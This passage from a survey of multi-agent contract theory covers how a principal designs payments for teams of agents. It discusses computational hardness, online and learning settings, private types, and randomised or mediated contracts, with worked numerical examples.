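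No such scheme exists for submodular rewards. In the hard case that Dütting and colleagues construct, a fifth of the agents are good and the best contract hires exactly those. To come within about 3% of the best profit, an algorithm has to find a set that contains at least half of the good agents and is no larger than the good group. Queries about large sets give no useful information, and a query about a small set reveals only whether it contains many good agents. Very few small sets do, so an algorithm needs exponentially many queries to have a realistic chance of finding one. Demand queries don't help here either.

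Gross substitutes are a class of rewards between additive and submodular. If one agent controls all the actions, a polynomial-time algorithm finds the best contract for these rewards. With several agents, even an approximation scheme is impossible unless P = NP, as Feldman and colleagues show. In their hard cases, each agent can fill one job and the reward is the value of the best assignment. That value is easy to compute, but if one agent stops working, the best assignment of the others may change, so his marginal contribution, and therefore his pay, depends on the whole team. An approximation scheme does exist if the agents fall into separate groups and only a limited number from each group can contribute.

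For subadditive rewards, an algorithm that makes polynomially many queries cannot guarantee more than a fraction of order 1/√*n* of the best profit. In the construction of Dütting and colleagues, a secret team of just over half the agents earns the principal about √*n* times as much as any other team, and each query excludes only a few candidates for it. The reward function differs from a submodular one by only a constant factor. In related problems, such as auctions of many goods, a change this small matters much less. In this problem, pay depends on differences between values of f, which can change a great deal when the values change moderately.

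Complements can be harder still. For supermodular rewards, Deo-Campo Vuong and colleagues proved in 2024 that no polynomial-time algorithm guarantees any constant fraction of the optimum unless P = NP. Some cases are still tractable. When all tasks must succeed and the agents have equal costs but different probabilities of success, the principal can rank them by how many times more likely each is to succeed when he works. Babaioff and colleagues show that the best team always consists of some number of agents from the top of this list, so the principal has only *n* + 1 teams to compare.

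### Hiring before the whole team is known

The algorithms above assume that the principal knows which agents are available. In *Online Multi-Agent Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and colleagues, 2026), the agents arrive one at a time. The principal knows f, the costs and each agent's probability of arriving, but she has to make each agent an offer as soon as that agent arrives and cannot change it later. After the last offer, the agents decide whether to work.

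For submodular rewards, the principal can still secure a constant fraction of what she would earn if she knew in advance which agents would arrive. She hires an agent if he adds more than a set threshold to the reward of the team so far, as long as the team's total reward stays below a cap. Because later arrivals may reduce how much his work adds, she offers him twice the smallest share that would get him to work at that point. Some of the agents she hires may still choose to free-ride, but they account for at most half of the team's reward. No policy guarantees a constant fraction for XOS rewards. The guarantee also fails for submodular rewards if the offers must let each agent make a choice on arrival that remains best for him whatever happens later.

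A principal who doesn't know the costs or the reward function has to learn them from the results of earlier contracts. Dütting and colleagues note that research on this problem typically considers a single agent. *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* (Poiani and Bernasconi, 2026) studies a principal who offers a contract in each of *T* rounds to an agent who works or doesn't, and who sees only the outcomes. Her regret is the total profit she loses compared with the best fixed contract. If the agent's cost is the same in every round, the lowest regret she can guarantee is of order √T. If it can change arbitrarily from round to round, the order is T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, these average 0.1% and 1% of the value of a success per round.

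When the cost is fixed, the method narrows it down by a kind of binary search and then settles on a contract that allows for the remaining error. The allowance matters because a slight underpayment can be much worse than a slight overpayment. In the example of substitutes, the single worker needs a share of 0.5 to work. If the principal offers 0.51, she loses only 0.005 in expectation, but if she offers 0.49, the worker stops working and she loses her whole profit of 0.25.

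A team would be harder to learn about. The smallest share that gets an agent to work depends on his marginal contribution, which is the difference between the project's success rates with and without his effort. To estimate it, the principal would need results from both cases, but she cannot see which agents worked to produce a given result.

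## Any number of actions and any joint outcome distribution

An agent who can only work or stay idle has just one way to deviate. In most jobs he could also do part of the work, and most projects have more than two possible outcomes. Cacciamani and colleagues' general model from the first section allows for both. It puts no condition on how efforts combine, so they may be substitutes, complements or a mixture of the two.

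### One linear program per agent and profile

As before, the principal finds the cheapest payments for each profile and then compares the profits. For agent *i* and profile a, she minimizes his expected pay, Σ Fₐ(ω) pᵢ(ω), subject to his incentive constraints. This linear program has one unknown per outcome and one constraint per alternative action.

Suppose that two agents can each supply 0, 1 or 2 units of effort, at a cost of 0, 0.03 or 0.10. The project succeeds with probability 0.1, 0.4, 0.6, 0.75 or 0.85 when total effort is 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 units, and success is worth 1. With only two outcomes, the principal loses nothing by paying only after success, as Feldman and colleagues note, so each program reduces to finding the smallest share that induces the required effort. Profiles that differ only in which agent supplies which effort are equivalent, which leaves six to compare.

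| Units supplied | Chance of success | Reward minus costs | First agent's share | Second agent's share | Principal's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 2 and 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.39 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| 2 and 1 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.34 |

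The first best is for both agents to supply 2 units, which yields a surplus of 0.65. The principal instead pays each agent 15% of the reward to supply 1 unit, and keeps 0.42.

Getting 2 units from each agent is expensive because the binding deviation is a small cut in effort. If his colleague supplies 2, an agent who drops from 2 units to 1 saves 0.07 and lowers the chance of success by 0.10, so he needs a share of 0.70 to keep supplying 2. Stopping altogether saves him 0.10 but lowers the chance by 0.25, so a share of 0.40 is enough to prevent that. A model that allowed only 2 units or none would leave out the smaller cut and understate the required share as 0.40.

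The agents' efforts are substitutes, so the share an agent needs for the same effort also depends on how much his colleague supplies. To supply 1 unit, he needs a share of 0.10 if the colleague is idle, because the unit then raises the chance of success by 0.30. He needs 0.15 if the colleague supplies 1 unit, when his own unit adds 0.20, and 0.20 if the colleague supplies 2, when it adds 0.15.

### Profiles that no payments can induce

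Large enough payments would make both agents supply 2 units, but this would be unprofitable. For some other profiles, the linear program has no solution, however large the payments. This happens exactly when Hermalin and Katz's condition from the single-agent problem applies to some agent, meaning that a mixture of his other actions costs him less and produces the same outcome probabilities while his colleagues stick to the profile. Limited liability doesn't affect whether a solution exists, because adding a large enough constant to all of an agent's payments makes them non-negative without changing what he prefers.

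In the example, suppose that 1 unit cost 0.06 instead of 0.03. An agent whose colleague supplies 1 unit would then need a share of at least 0.30 to prefer 1 unit to none, but at most 0.27 to prefer 1 unit to 2. No share satisfies both conditions, because he could match the success rate of 1 unit at an average cost of 0.057 by choosing 2 units with probability 4/7 and none otherwise. The principal could still induce him to supply 1 unit if his colleague supplied none or 2, with a share of exactly 0.20 or 0.40 respectively. So whether the principal can induce an action from one agent may depend on what the other agents do.

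This difficulty hardly arises when each agent has only two actions. Feldman notes that the principal can then induce any set of agents to work. This holds only if each of those agents makes some difference to the outcome. When agents also have intermediate actions, the principal has to find out which action profiles she can induce as well as which is best.

### A fast method for a very long list

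If each of *n* agents has ℓ actions, there are ℓⁿ action profiles. The procedure solves *n* small programs for each profile, so its running time is polynomial in the size of the table listing every profile's outcome probabilities. Cacciamani and colleagues therefore regard computing the best contract as easy in their model. But the table soon becomes unmanageable. With three actions each, ten agents have 59,049 profiles and twenty have about 3.5 billion.

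Many projects have a much shorter description. If success depended only on total effort, as in the example, 41 numbers would describe the success rates for twenty agents. If the agents were also identical, only the number of agents at each effort level would matter, so the principal would have just 231 essentially different profiles to compare. In general, a short description doesn't shorten the search in this way. *Sources of Complexity in Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* (2026) models agents who can each pick any subset of their own tasks, so an agent with ten tasks has 1,024 actions. In this model, a good contract can be hard to compute even with a compact description of this kind.

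The procedure is easy partly because the principal can choose the equilibrium. Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026), in *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, drop this assumption. They train a neural network to design contracts for two agents with 2 to 16 actions each and 2 to 10 outcomes. There are at most 256 action profiles, few enough for the linear programs. But they assume the agents play the most evenly spread correlated equilibrium, where a correlated equilibrium is a lottery over profiles with private recommendations that each agent is willing to follow. The principal can no longer fix a profile and then find payments for it, because any change in the payments may change the whole lottery.

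On random problems with rewards between −5 and 5, the network's contracts raised the principal's average profit by 0.25 over paying nothing, according to the fast equilibrium predictor used in training. When Thoma and colleagues computed the equilibria with an exact solver, the gain fell to 0.05, and only 52% of the contracts left her at least as well off as no contract. The network had partly learned to exploit the predictor's errors. The computation also grows in proportion to the size of the table, so the method doesn't remove the limit on the number of agents.

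### Comparing the team with a single agent

Cacciamani and colleagues measure the principal's loss from having several people do the work by comparing the team with a merged agent, who controls all the actions and bears all their costs. In the example, the merged agent would supply 2 units for a share of 0.15, which leaves the principal 0.51. Each team member also needs a share of 0.15, because in both cases giving up one unit saves 0.03 and lowers the chance of success by 0.20. But the principal has to pay this share twice, so she keeps only 0.42.

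They prove that the team earns her at least as much as a merged agent whose costs are *n* times as high. To see why, let p(ω) be the best payment rule for that merged agent, and let a be the profile he chooses. He prefers a to every other profile, including the profile a′ that differs from it only in the action of agent *i*. In that comparison, the costs of all the other actions are the same on both sides and cancel, which leaves

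Σ Fₐ(ω) p(ω) − n cᵢ(aᵢ) ≥ Σ Fₐ′(ω) p(ω) − n cᵢ(a′ᵢ).

Dividing by *n* gives

Σ Fₐ(ω) p(ω)/n − cᵢ(aᵢ) ≥ Σ Fₐ′(ω) p(ω)/n − cᵢ(a′ᵢ).

This is agent *i*'s incentive constraint when he receives p(ω)/n. So if the principal splits the merged agent's payment equally, profile a is an equilibrium of the team. Her profit is the same because she pays the same total and gets the same outcome distribution.

In the example, the bound is exact. With doubled costs, the merged agent needs a share of 0.30 to supply 2 units, and the principal keeps 0.42, the same as with the team. The bound can be loose in other cases. The pair of complements from the first section earns her 0.48, while the bound guarantees only 0.32. The pair of substitutes from that section earns her 0.25, while the bound guarantees nothing, because with doubled costs even one worker would need the whole reward.

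Nevertheless, no factor that grows more slowly than *n* works in general. Suppose that a project's chance of success equals the fraction of 10,000 agents who work, and that working costs each of them 0.0000005. One agent changes the chance of success by only 0.0001, so he needs a 0.005 share of the reward to work. The principal earns the most by hiring 100 agents, who together take half the reward, leaving her an expected profit of 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. A merged agent with costs 100 times as high would do all the work for half the reward and leave her 0.5. Multiplying costs by 100, the square root of the number of agents, is far from enough to account for the loss. Cacciamani and colleagues prove this for *n* raised to any power less than 1, and their construction works for every factor of lower order than *n*.

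A team isn't always worse than a merged agent. The merged agent can change several actions at once, which separate agents cannot do without coordinating. Suppose two offices share a records system that works with probability 0.7 if both keep their old software and 0.8 if both switch, but never if only one does. Switching costs each office 0.04. If both are supposed to switch, an office that refused would ruin the system, so 5% of the reward is enough for each office, and the principal keeps 0.72. A merged agent could keep the old software in both places, which would save 0.08 and reduce the chance of success by only 0.1. It would need 80% of the reward to switch, so the principal would rather pay it nothing and earn 0.7.

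The team's advantage here depends on which equilibrium the offices play. With shares of 0.05, it is also an equilibrium for both offices to keep the old software, which gives each of them 0.035 instead of nothing. If they coordinated on that equilibrium, the principal would earn only 0.63.

### Equal shares of the reward

Suppose a linear contract gives each of the n agents the same share of the reward, s = 1/(n(1 + δ)), where δ is any positive number. Then any action profile a that maximizes sR(a) − C(a) is an equilibrium, where R(a) is the expected reward and C(a) is the sum of all costs. When one agent changes his action, his expected payoff changes by exactly as much as this expression, because nobody else's cost changes. He therefore cannot raise his payoff when the expression is already at its maximum.

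Multiplying the expression by n(1 + δ) turns it into R(a) − n(1 + δ)C(a). So the same profile maximizes the surplus that would result if all costs were n(1 + δ) times as high. Call this maximum V. The agents together receive 1/(1 + δ) of the reward, and the principal keeps the rest:

δ/(1 + δ) · R(a) ≥ δ/(1 + δ) · V.

With δ = 1 in the example, each agent receives a quarter of the reward. If costs were four times as high, the best profile would be 1 unit each, with a surplus of 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36, so the principal is guaranteed at least 0.18. She actually earns 0.30. A lower share of 0.15 each would earn her 0.42 but guarantee her only 0.14, so the guarantee is a poor guide to the best share.

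It is more informative about the kinds of projects for which equal shares work well. For a given profile with reward R and total cost C, the best choice of δ secures a profit of at least

(√R − √(nC))²

as long as nC is below R. With ten agents and a reward of 1, this is 0.81 if the total cost is 0.001 and 0.47 if it is 0.01. At a total cost of 0.1 it is zero, even though the work would still create a surplus of 0.9. The guarantee is useful when teams are small or their work is cheap compared with what it produces, and it becomes empty once costs reach 1/*n* of the reward in every profile.

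Unlike the approximation methods for binary actions, this result requires no assumption about substitutes or complements. It is consistent with the hardness results for complements because it guarantees a fraction of a much smaller benchmark. The guarantee applies only to the equilibrium described above, and the same shares may allow worse equilibria.

### When agents have private types

So far the principal has known every agent's costs. Now suppose each agent has a private type that determines his costs and perhaps how his actions affect the outcome. The principal knows only how likely each type is. She announces which actions she will recommend and what she will pay for every combination of reported types. The agents then report their types and choose their actions. Cacciamani and colleagues require that each agent do best by reporting his type honestly and taking the recommended action,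 whatever the others' types are, as long as the others do the same.

Under limited liability, the guarantee for equal shares now fails. Suppose two agents succeed for certain if both work, with probability 0.1 if one does and never if neither does. Working costs each agent 0.1 with probability 1%, and 1 otherwise. Only a pair of low-cost agents creates a surplus. To make both of them work, the principal must promise each a share of at least 1/9. But a high-cost agent with a low-cost colleague could then claim to have a low cost, stay idle and collect 0.1 × 1/9, or about 0.011, in expectation. The principal has to pay him at least that much to report his cost truthfully.

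A mixed pair is 198 times as likely as a pair of low-cost agents, so these payments for honesty would cost the principal more than she earns from low-cost pairs, and her best profit is zero. Yet even with costs four times as high, two low-cost agents would create a surplus of 0.2, and under the guarantee with δ = 1 she would have received half of it whenever such a pair was drawn. Cacciamani and colleagues construct a similar example for every cost factor. The loss here is tiny in absolute terms, because only one draw in 10,000 produces a low-cost pair.

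The guarantee holds again if payments may be negative. Each agent still receives 1/(n(1 + δ)) of the reward, but the principal subtracts the costs of the actions she recommended to the others, calculated from their reports. Each agent's payoff is then his share of the reward minus everyone's costs. The principal recommends the profile that maximizes this amount given the reported types, so no agent can gain by lying or disobeying. Because the profile in which nobody works has zero cost, no agent expects to lose by taking part.

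In the example with δ = 1, two low-cost agents each receive 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.15 after success, which covers their cost. A high-cost agent who claimed to have a low cost and stayed idle would expect 0.025 − 0.1, a loss of 0.075. The principal therefore no longer has to pay him to report his cost honestly, and she keeps 0.7 whenever both agents have low costs. But each low-cost agent would owe her 0.1 if the project failed.

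If types were known, the principal could use negative payments to take the entire surplus, by paying each agent the full reward minus a suitable constant. Private types prevent this. Suppose a project worth 1 needs all 100 agents to work. With probability 1/4 none of them has any cost, and otherwise one of them, chosen at random, has a cost of 0.05. If the principal runs the project when an agent reports this cost, she must pay him at least 0.05. She must then pay him as much when nobody has a cost, or he would claim to have one. This applies to every agent, so if she always ran the project, she would pay out 5 in total whenever nobody has a cost. She earns more by running it only when all agents report zero cost, which gives her 0.25 on average out of a possible surplus of about 0.96.

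If types only scale the agents' costs and range upwards from zero, and higher types are never more likely than lower ones, there is a guarantee relative to the true surplus, but it is weak. At the best choice of δ, it is 3.7% of the surplus for two agents and 0.4% for three.

### Matching tasks to agents

These mechanisms still require the principal to list all combinations of types and actions. Bollini, Castiglioni and Marchesi (2026), in *Matching Tasks to Agents*, find a case where she can avoid this. She has one task and gives it to at most one of *N* agents. Each agent privately knows his cost of effort, *c*, and his probability of success if he works, *p*. The agent who receives the task can still do nothing, in which case the task fails.

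An agent's type consists of his cost of working c and his probability of success p, but only the ratio c/p affects his incentives, because it is the smallest payment on success that makes him willing to work. An agent who succeeds with probability 0.8 at a cost of 0.08 and one who succeeds with probability 0.4 at a cost of 0.04 both accept any payment on success of at least 0.1, so no payment rule gives them different reasons to lie. The principal still cares which one she gets, because the first succeeds twice as often.

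Agents report honestly only if reporting a higher ratio never raises their chance of getting the task. Bollini and colleagues score each type by the profit from paying that type his ratio, minus what the principal loses by having to pay cheaper types more. The principal gives the task to the agent with the highest positive score, after adjusting the scores if they do not fall as the ratio rises. If the winner succeeds, she can pay him the highest ratio he could have reported and still won, as in an auction. Honest reporting is then best for him whatever the others report.

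For example, let each agent be equally likely to be a low-cost type, with p = 0.8 and c = 0.08, or a high-cost type, with p = 0.9 and c = 0.45. The ratios c/p are 0.1 and 0.5. The low-cost type's score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The high-cost type yields 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, but accepting him raises the low-cost type's payment for success by 0.4. Since the low-cost type succeeds with probability 0.8, the high-cost type's score is 0.45 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.13. With a single agent, the principal would offer 0.5 and earn 0.425 on average. With two agents she earns about 0.57, because a low-cost agent who faces a low-cost rival can no longer demand 0.5. If she could see their types, she would earn about 0.65.

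In the worst case, the principal loses much more when the agents' types are private. With *N* agents and *K* possible types per agent, she can always secure at least 1/(*NK*) of what she would earn if she knew the types, by choosing one agent and one payment in advance. Bollini and colleagues construct cases in which no mechanism secures more than 8/(*NK*) of that amount.

With several tasks, a best mechanism may not exist. In one example, two agents face two tasks, and each agent may do at most one. Nearly all agents are experts, who complete the first task for certain at a cost of 0.25 but cannot do the second. The rest are novices, who complete either task with probability 0.1, at a cost of 0.01 for the first and 0.2 for the second. If the principal pays experts 0.25 for completing the first task, a novice gains 0.1 × 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.015 by posing as an expert.

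The principal can pay only for completed tasks, so to reward honest novices she occasionally gives them the second task with a very large payment. Each assignment wastes a little effort. If she makes these assignments half as likely and raises the payment to match, she preserves the reward for honesty and wastes less effort, so she can improve on any mechanism of this kind. But if the probability fell to zero, the reward would disappear. Her profit can therefore get as close as she likes to a limit, but no mechanism reaches it. The limit is at least 0.749, compared with a profit of 0.743 if she never used the second task. For a fixed number of agents, Bollini and colleagues give a polynomial-time method that comes within any chosen percentage of the limit.

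## Private recommendations and randomised pay

The contracts so far implement one known action profile and pay each agent according to the outcome alone. A principal can instead draw the profile at random and tell each agent only his own action. Before the draw, she announces and commits to the probability μ(a) of each profile a and to payments πᵢ(a, ω), which depend on both the drawn profile and the outcome ω.

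An agent who hears the recommendation aᵢ does not know what his colleagues heard, but he can work out how likely each possibility is. He obeys if, for every alternative action a′ᵢ,

Σ μ(a) [Σ Fₐ(ω) πᵢ(a, ω) − cᵢ(aᵢ)] ≥ Σ μ(a) [Σ Fₐ′(ω) πᵢ(a, ω) − cᵢ(a′ᵢ)].

The outer sums run over the profiles in which his action is aᵢ, and a′ is the profile that results if he alone switches to a′ᵢ. His payments on the right-hand side still depend on a, because the principal knows what she recommended but cannot see that he disobeyed.

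This kind of randomness can help the principal only when there are several agents, because the principal can then concentrate pay in the draws where an agent has the least opportunity to free-ride. A single agent knows the whole draw once he hears his part, so only his average pay matters to him.

### Paying only the lone worker

Cacciamani and colleagues give an example with two agents and a project that is worth 1 if it succeeds. Working costs each agent 2/5. The project succeeds for certain if both work, with probability 2/5 if only one does, and never if neither does.

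Under a fixed contract that makes both agents work, an agent who stopped working would lower the chance of success by 3/5, so each needs a payment of (2/5)/(3/5) = 2/3 after success. The two payments total 4/3, which is more than the project earns. If only one agent worked, that agent would need the whole reward. The best fixed contract therefore earns the principal nothing, even though joint work creates a surplus of 1/5.

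Suppose she instead draws one of three profiles with equal probability and pays only a lone worker who succeeds.

| Draw | Chance of success | Payment after success | Principal's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both work | 1 | None | 1 |
| Only the first works | 2/5 | 2 to the first | −2/5 |
| Only the second works | 2/5 | 2 to the second | −2/5 |

An agent told to work thinks his colleague is equally likely to be working or idle. If he obeys, his expected pay is 1/2 × 2/5 × 2 = 2/5, which just covers his cost of effort. If he stays idle instead, he expects nothing, because the project fails if his colleague is also idle, and he receives no pay if his colleague works. An agent told to stay idle is never paid, so working would take effort for no reward. Both agents therefore obey, and the principal earns 1/15 on average.

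A fixed contract has to compensate each agent for not free-riding, whereas the lottery pays an agent only when he has no colleague's work to exploit. The principal receives all the surplus.

She can raise her profit by drawing joint work more often. If joint work has probability q and the two other draws are equally likely, the prize for a lone success has to be (1 + q)/(1 − q), and her profit is q/5. With q = 0.9 the prize is 19 and the profit is 0.18, and with q = 0.99 the prize is 199 and the profit is 0.198. But at q = 1 no agent ever works alone, so there is no draw in which to award the prize, and she must again pay each agent 2/3.

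### Why there may be no best lottery

Cacciamani and colleagues use a second example to prove that an optimal randomised contract may not exist. The first agent can run a project normally or use it as a test, at no cost to himself. The second agent can work at a cost of 1/4 or stay idle. A normal run succeeds for certain if the second agent works and half the time if he doesn't, and success is worth 1. A test earns nothing but reveals whether the second agent worked.

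Without tests, the principal must pay the second agent 1/2 after success to make him work, so she keeps 1/2. She earns the same by paying nothing and letting him stay idle.

Now let her order a test with a small probability ε, without telling the second agent, and pay him 1/(4ε) if the test shows that he worked. His expected pay is 1/4 if he works and zero if he doesn't, so he is willing to work. The first agent has no cost and no pay, so he has no reason to disobey. The principal earns

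1 − ε − 1/4 = 3/4 − ε.

If she tests one time in ten, the prize is 2.5 and her profit is 0.65. If she tests one time in a hundred, the prize rises to 25 and her profit to 0.74. Her profit cannot reach 3/4, because that is the entire surplus from a normal run with work, and every test loses some of it. If she never tests, the incentive disappears and her profit drops to 1/2.

In this example, the payment could depend on the outcome alone, since only a test can produce the outcome that triggers it. Only the timing of the tests has to stay secret. But in the lone-worker example, success looks the same whoever worked, so the payment has to depend on the draw.

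The principal can still compute a contract that comes as close to the limit as she likes. The probabilities μ(a) and the payments πᵢ(a, ω) are both unknown and appear multiplied together, so Cacciamani and colleagues replace each product with a single unknown, xᵢ(a, ω) = μ(a)πᵢ(a, ω), the payment weighted by the probability that a is drawn. The profit and all the incentive constraints are linear in μ and x, so one linear program covers every profile at once. Dividing x by μ(a) then recovers the payments.

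The division fails if the program gives a draw zero probability but a positive weighted payment. In the test example it would do exactly this, and report a profit of 3/4 from tests that never happen. Cacciamani and colleagues therefore add the constraint

xᵢ(a, ω) ≤ M μ(a),

which means that no payment may exceed a cap M. The test must then have a probability of at least 1/(4M), and the profit is 3/4 − 1/(4M). A cap of 25 gives 0.74, as above.

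A high enough cap provably brings the profit within any chosen distance of the limit, and the computation takes polynomial time in the size of the table of outcome probabilities. The cap used in the proof can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. A computer can handle it easily because it only stores the digits, but the principal would need to be able to pay that amount.

Lotteries can make the computation easier. When agents have private types, finding the best fixed contract is NP-hard even with one agent, but the linear program extends to this case and finds a nearly optimal randomised contract in polynomial time.

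### Lotteries with fixed shares

A principal may be unable to make pay depend on a secret random draw. In *Black-Box Lifting and Robustness Theorems for Multi-Agent Contracts*, Dütting, Ezra and colleagues (2025) ask what she can still gain from lotteries when she fixes and announces each agent's share αᵢ of the reward in advance. These shares define an ordinary game among the agents, and the answer depends on which equilibria she can expect them to play.

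In a mixed Nash equilibrium, each agent randomises independently of the others. In a correlated equilibrium, a lottery μ selects the whole profile, and every agent is willing to follow each recommendation after he hears it. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, he only has to be willing to follow the lottery before he hears anything. His alternative is to commit to a single action a′ᵢ whatever the draw, so the requirement is

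Σ μ(a) [αᵢ R(a) − cᵢ(aᵢ)] ≥ Σ μ(a) [αᵢ R(a′) − cᵢ(a′ᵢ)],

where both sums now run over all profiles, and R is the expected reward. Every pure equilibrium is also a mixed one, every mixed equilibrium is correlated, and every correlated equilibrium is coarse correlated. Coarse correlated equilibria matter even without a mediator, because they describe the long-run behaviour of agents who follow common rules for learning from experience.

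Randomising effort can help the principal, as in an example that Dütting and colleagues adapt from Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan. Two agents can each work at a cost of 1, and the reward is 180 if one works and 200 if both do. In the best pure equilibrium, both work. Each adds 20 and so needs a 1/20 share of the reward, which leaves the principal 180. If each agent instead works with probability 0.9, his work adds 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 180 = 36 on average, so a share of 1/36 is enough. The expected reward falls to 194.4, but the principal keeps more of it, 183.6.

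Private recommendations improve on this because they can rule out the case where nobody works. Suppose that both agents work with probability 0.7 and each works alone with probability 0.15. An agent told to work expects to add about 48, so he needs a share of only 2.1%. An agent told to stay idle knows that his colleague is working, and 2.1% of the 20 he would add by working would not cover his cost. The principal keeps about 186.

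When agents choose only whether to work, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria are the same, because an agent who commits to staying idle changes his behaviour only when the recommendation would have been to work, and the reverse holds for committing to work. With more actions, the two can differ. In another example from the paper, one agent has a small task that costs 0.75 and a large one that costs 8.5, and a second agent has one task that costs 0.25. All three tasks yield 10, the first agent's two tasks yield 5.5, and every other combination yields at most 1. A pure equilibrium in which the agents do all three tasks requires shares of 17/18 for the first agent and 1/18 for the second, which leaves nothing for the principal.

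Let the first agent's share be 0.925, and let the lottery call for all three tasks with probability 0.8 and for none otherwise. The first agent breaks even by following it. If he committed in advance to doing only the small task, he would expect 0.8 × 0.925 − 0.75 = −0.01, which is worse. The second agent has no profitable commitment either, and the principal earns about 0.16. But once the first agent learns that the lottery has called for all three tasks, he would earn 0.925 − 0.75 = 0.175 by doing only the small one. The lottery is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium but not a correlated equilibrium, and a principal who sent these recommendations could not expect him to obey.

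### How much lotteries can add

Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan conjectured in 2010 that for submodular rewards, the best mixed equilibrium is worth at most a constant factor more to the principal than the best pure one. Dütting and colleagues prove the conjecture with a more general lifting theorem, which covers the wider class of XOS rewards, coarse correlated equilibria and agents with any number of tasks. They show how to turn any contract and any of its coarse correlated equilibria into another contract with a pure equilibrium that earns the principal at least a constant fraction of the original amount.

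The proof is easiest to follow when agents only choose whether to work. It uses the function

Φ(S) = f(S) − Σ cᵢ/αᵢ,

where the sum runs over the agents in S. As in the argument for equal shares, a team that maximizes this function is a pure equilibrium, because an agent who changes his mind changes his own payoff by αᵢ times the change in Φ.

In the original lottery, no agent would gain by never working, so on average his cost divided by his share is at most what his work adds to the reward. For XOS rewards, the marginal contributions of a team's members add up to no more than its reward, so Φ is at least zero on average over the lottery. Multiplying all the shares by a factor γ > 1 divides the cost term by γ, so the new Φ averages at least 1 − 1/γ times the lottery's expected reward. The team with the highest new Φ has at least this average, and its reward is at least its Φ, so its reward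 is also at least 1 − 1/γ times the lottery's expected reward.

Higher shares could leave the principal with nothing. If no agent has more than 3/4 of the reward, Dütting and colleagues therefore split the agents into two groups whose shares each total at most 3/4. They pay only the group that produces more and multiply its shares by 7/6. That group's original reward was at least half of the total, and at least 1/7 of it remains under the new contract. The principal keeps at least 1/8 of what remains, so she secures at least 1/112 of the original expected reward. If one agent has more than 3/4, she either pays only him or drops him and doubles the other shares, and both options secure her a larger fraction.

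As a result, any algorithm that guarantees a constant fraction of the profit in the best pure equilibrium also guarantees a constant fraction of the profit in the best coarse correlated equilibrium. The factor of 112 is a worst-case bound from the proof, but the gain in the example with rewards of 180 and 200 was about 3%.

For other rewards, the gain varies. The table shows by what factor the best equilibrium of each type can improve on the best pure equilibrium when the principal chooses the best shares for each.

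| Rewards | Actions per agent | Mixed | Correlated | Coarse correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submodular or XOS | Any number | Constant | Constant | Constant |
| Subadditive | Any number | Between order √n and order n | Between order √n and order n | Between order √n and order n |
| Supermodular | Work or not | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| Supermodular | Any number | No gain | No gain | Unbounded |
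| General | Any number | Unbounded | Unbounded | Unbounded |

For the subadditive case, Dütting and colleagues construct a project in which two extra agents can work at no cost. What these two do determines which half of the paid agents add 1 each to the reward and which half add 2 each. If the paid agents know which half they are in, their shares use up the whole reward. If the two extra agents each toss a fair coin to decide what to do, every paid agent expects to add 1.5, and the shares total 8/9 of the reward. The principal keeps the remaining ninth of a reward of order √*n*, while no pure equilibrium earns her more than 6.5. However, the two extra agents receive no pay and are indifferent between their actions, so they have no incentive to toss fair coins.

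The gain can be small even when the factor is unbounded. In the example for general rewards, a mixed equilibrium yields a profit and no pure one does, so the ratio is infinite, but the profit is only about 0.025 on an expected reward of 2.2.

With supermodular rewards, a lottery gains the principal nothing if the agents' shares are fixed, but it can raise profit if payments depend on the draw. In the first example in this section, one worker raises the chance of success by 2/5 and a second raises it by another 3/5, so the agents are complements. The lottery there raised profit from zero to 1/15, using payments that depended on the draw. With fixed shares, the principal can replace any lottery over complements by having everyone who ever works work all the time. Each agent's work then adds at least as much as before, so the same shares are still enough to motivate it, and the reward is at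 least as high.

The whole gain comes from withholding pay when both agents work. With fixed shares, the same lottery would make matters worse, because an agent told to work would expect to raise the chance of success by 1/2, the average of 2/5 and 3/5, and would need 80% of the reward instead of two thirds.

### A secret principal among partners

Secret recommendations can also help partners who have no principal and must share exactly what they produce. *Mediated Partnerships* (Rahman and Obara, 2010) studies partners who receive private advice from a mediator and whose transfers to one another depend on that advice. An earlier working paper, *Secret Contracts for Efficient Partnerships* (Obara and Rahman, 2006), describes the device of a secret principal.

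Suppose that three partners can each work at a cost of 1. Their output is worth either 6 or nothing, and the probability of the good result is 0.3 times the number who work. Each partner's work adds 1.8 to expected output, but under equal sharing he receives only 0.6, which is less than his cost, so nobody works. If they appointed one partner as a permanent budget breaker who stays idle, the other two would work and the surplus would be 1.6, compared with 2.4 in the first best.

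A mediator can bring them closer. With probability 0.97 he tells everyone to work, and otherwise he picks one partner at random and secretly tells him to stay idle. The partners always split the output equally. If one partner was secretly idle and the result is good, that partner also pays each of the others 66.

A partner told to work puts the chance that a colleague is secretly idle at about 2%. His work raises the chance of the good result by 0.3, which brings him 0.6 from the split and an average of 0.4 from the possible payment of 66, enough to cover his cost of 1. A partner told to stay idle has no wish to work, because a good result would cost him 132. All the transfers stay within the partnership, and the expected surplus is 2.376.

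As in the partnerships of Legros and Matthews, the budget can balance because someone known to be innocent can keep what the others forfeit. Here that person is the partner told to stay idle. Rahman and Obara show that, in general, for every profitable deviation there must be some group behaviour under which at least one person can be identified as innocent from the results. This behaviour can differ between deviations.

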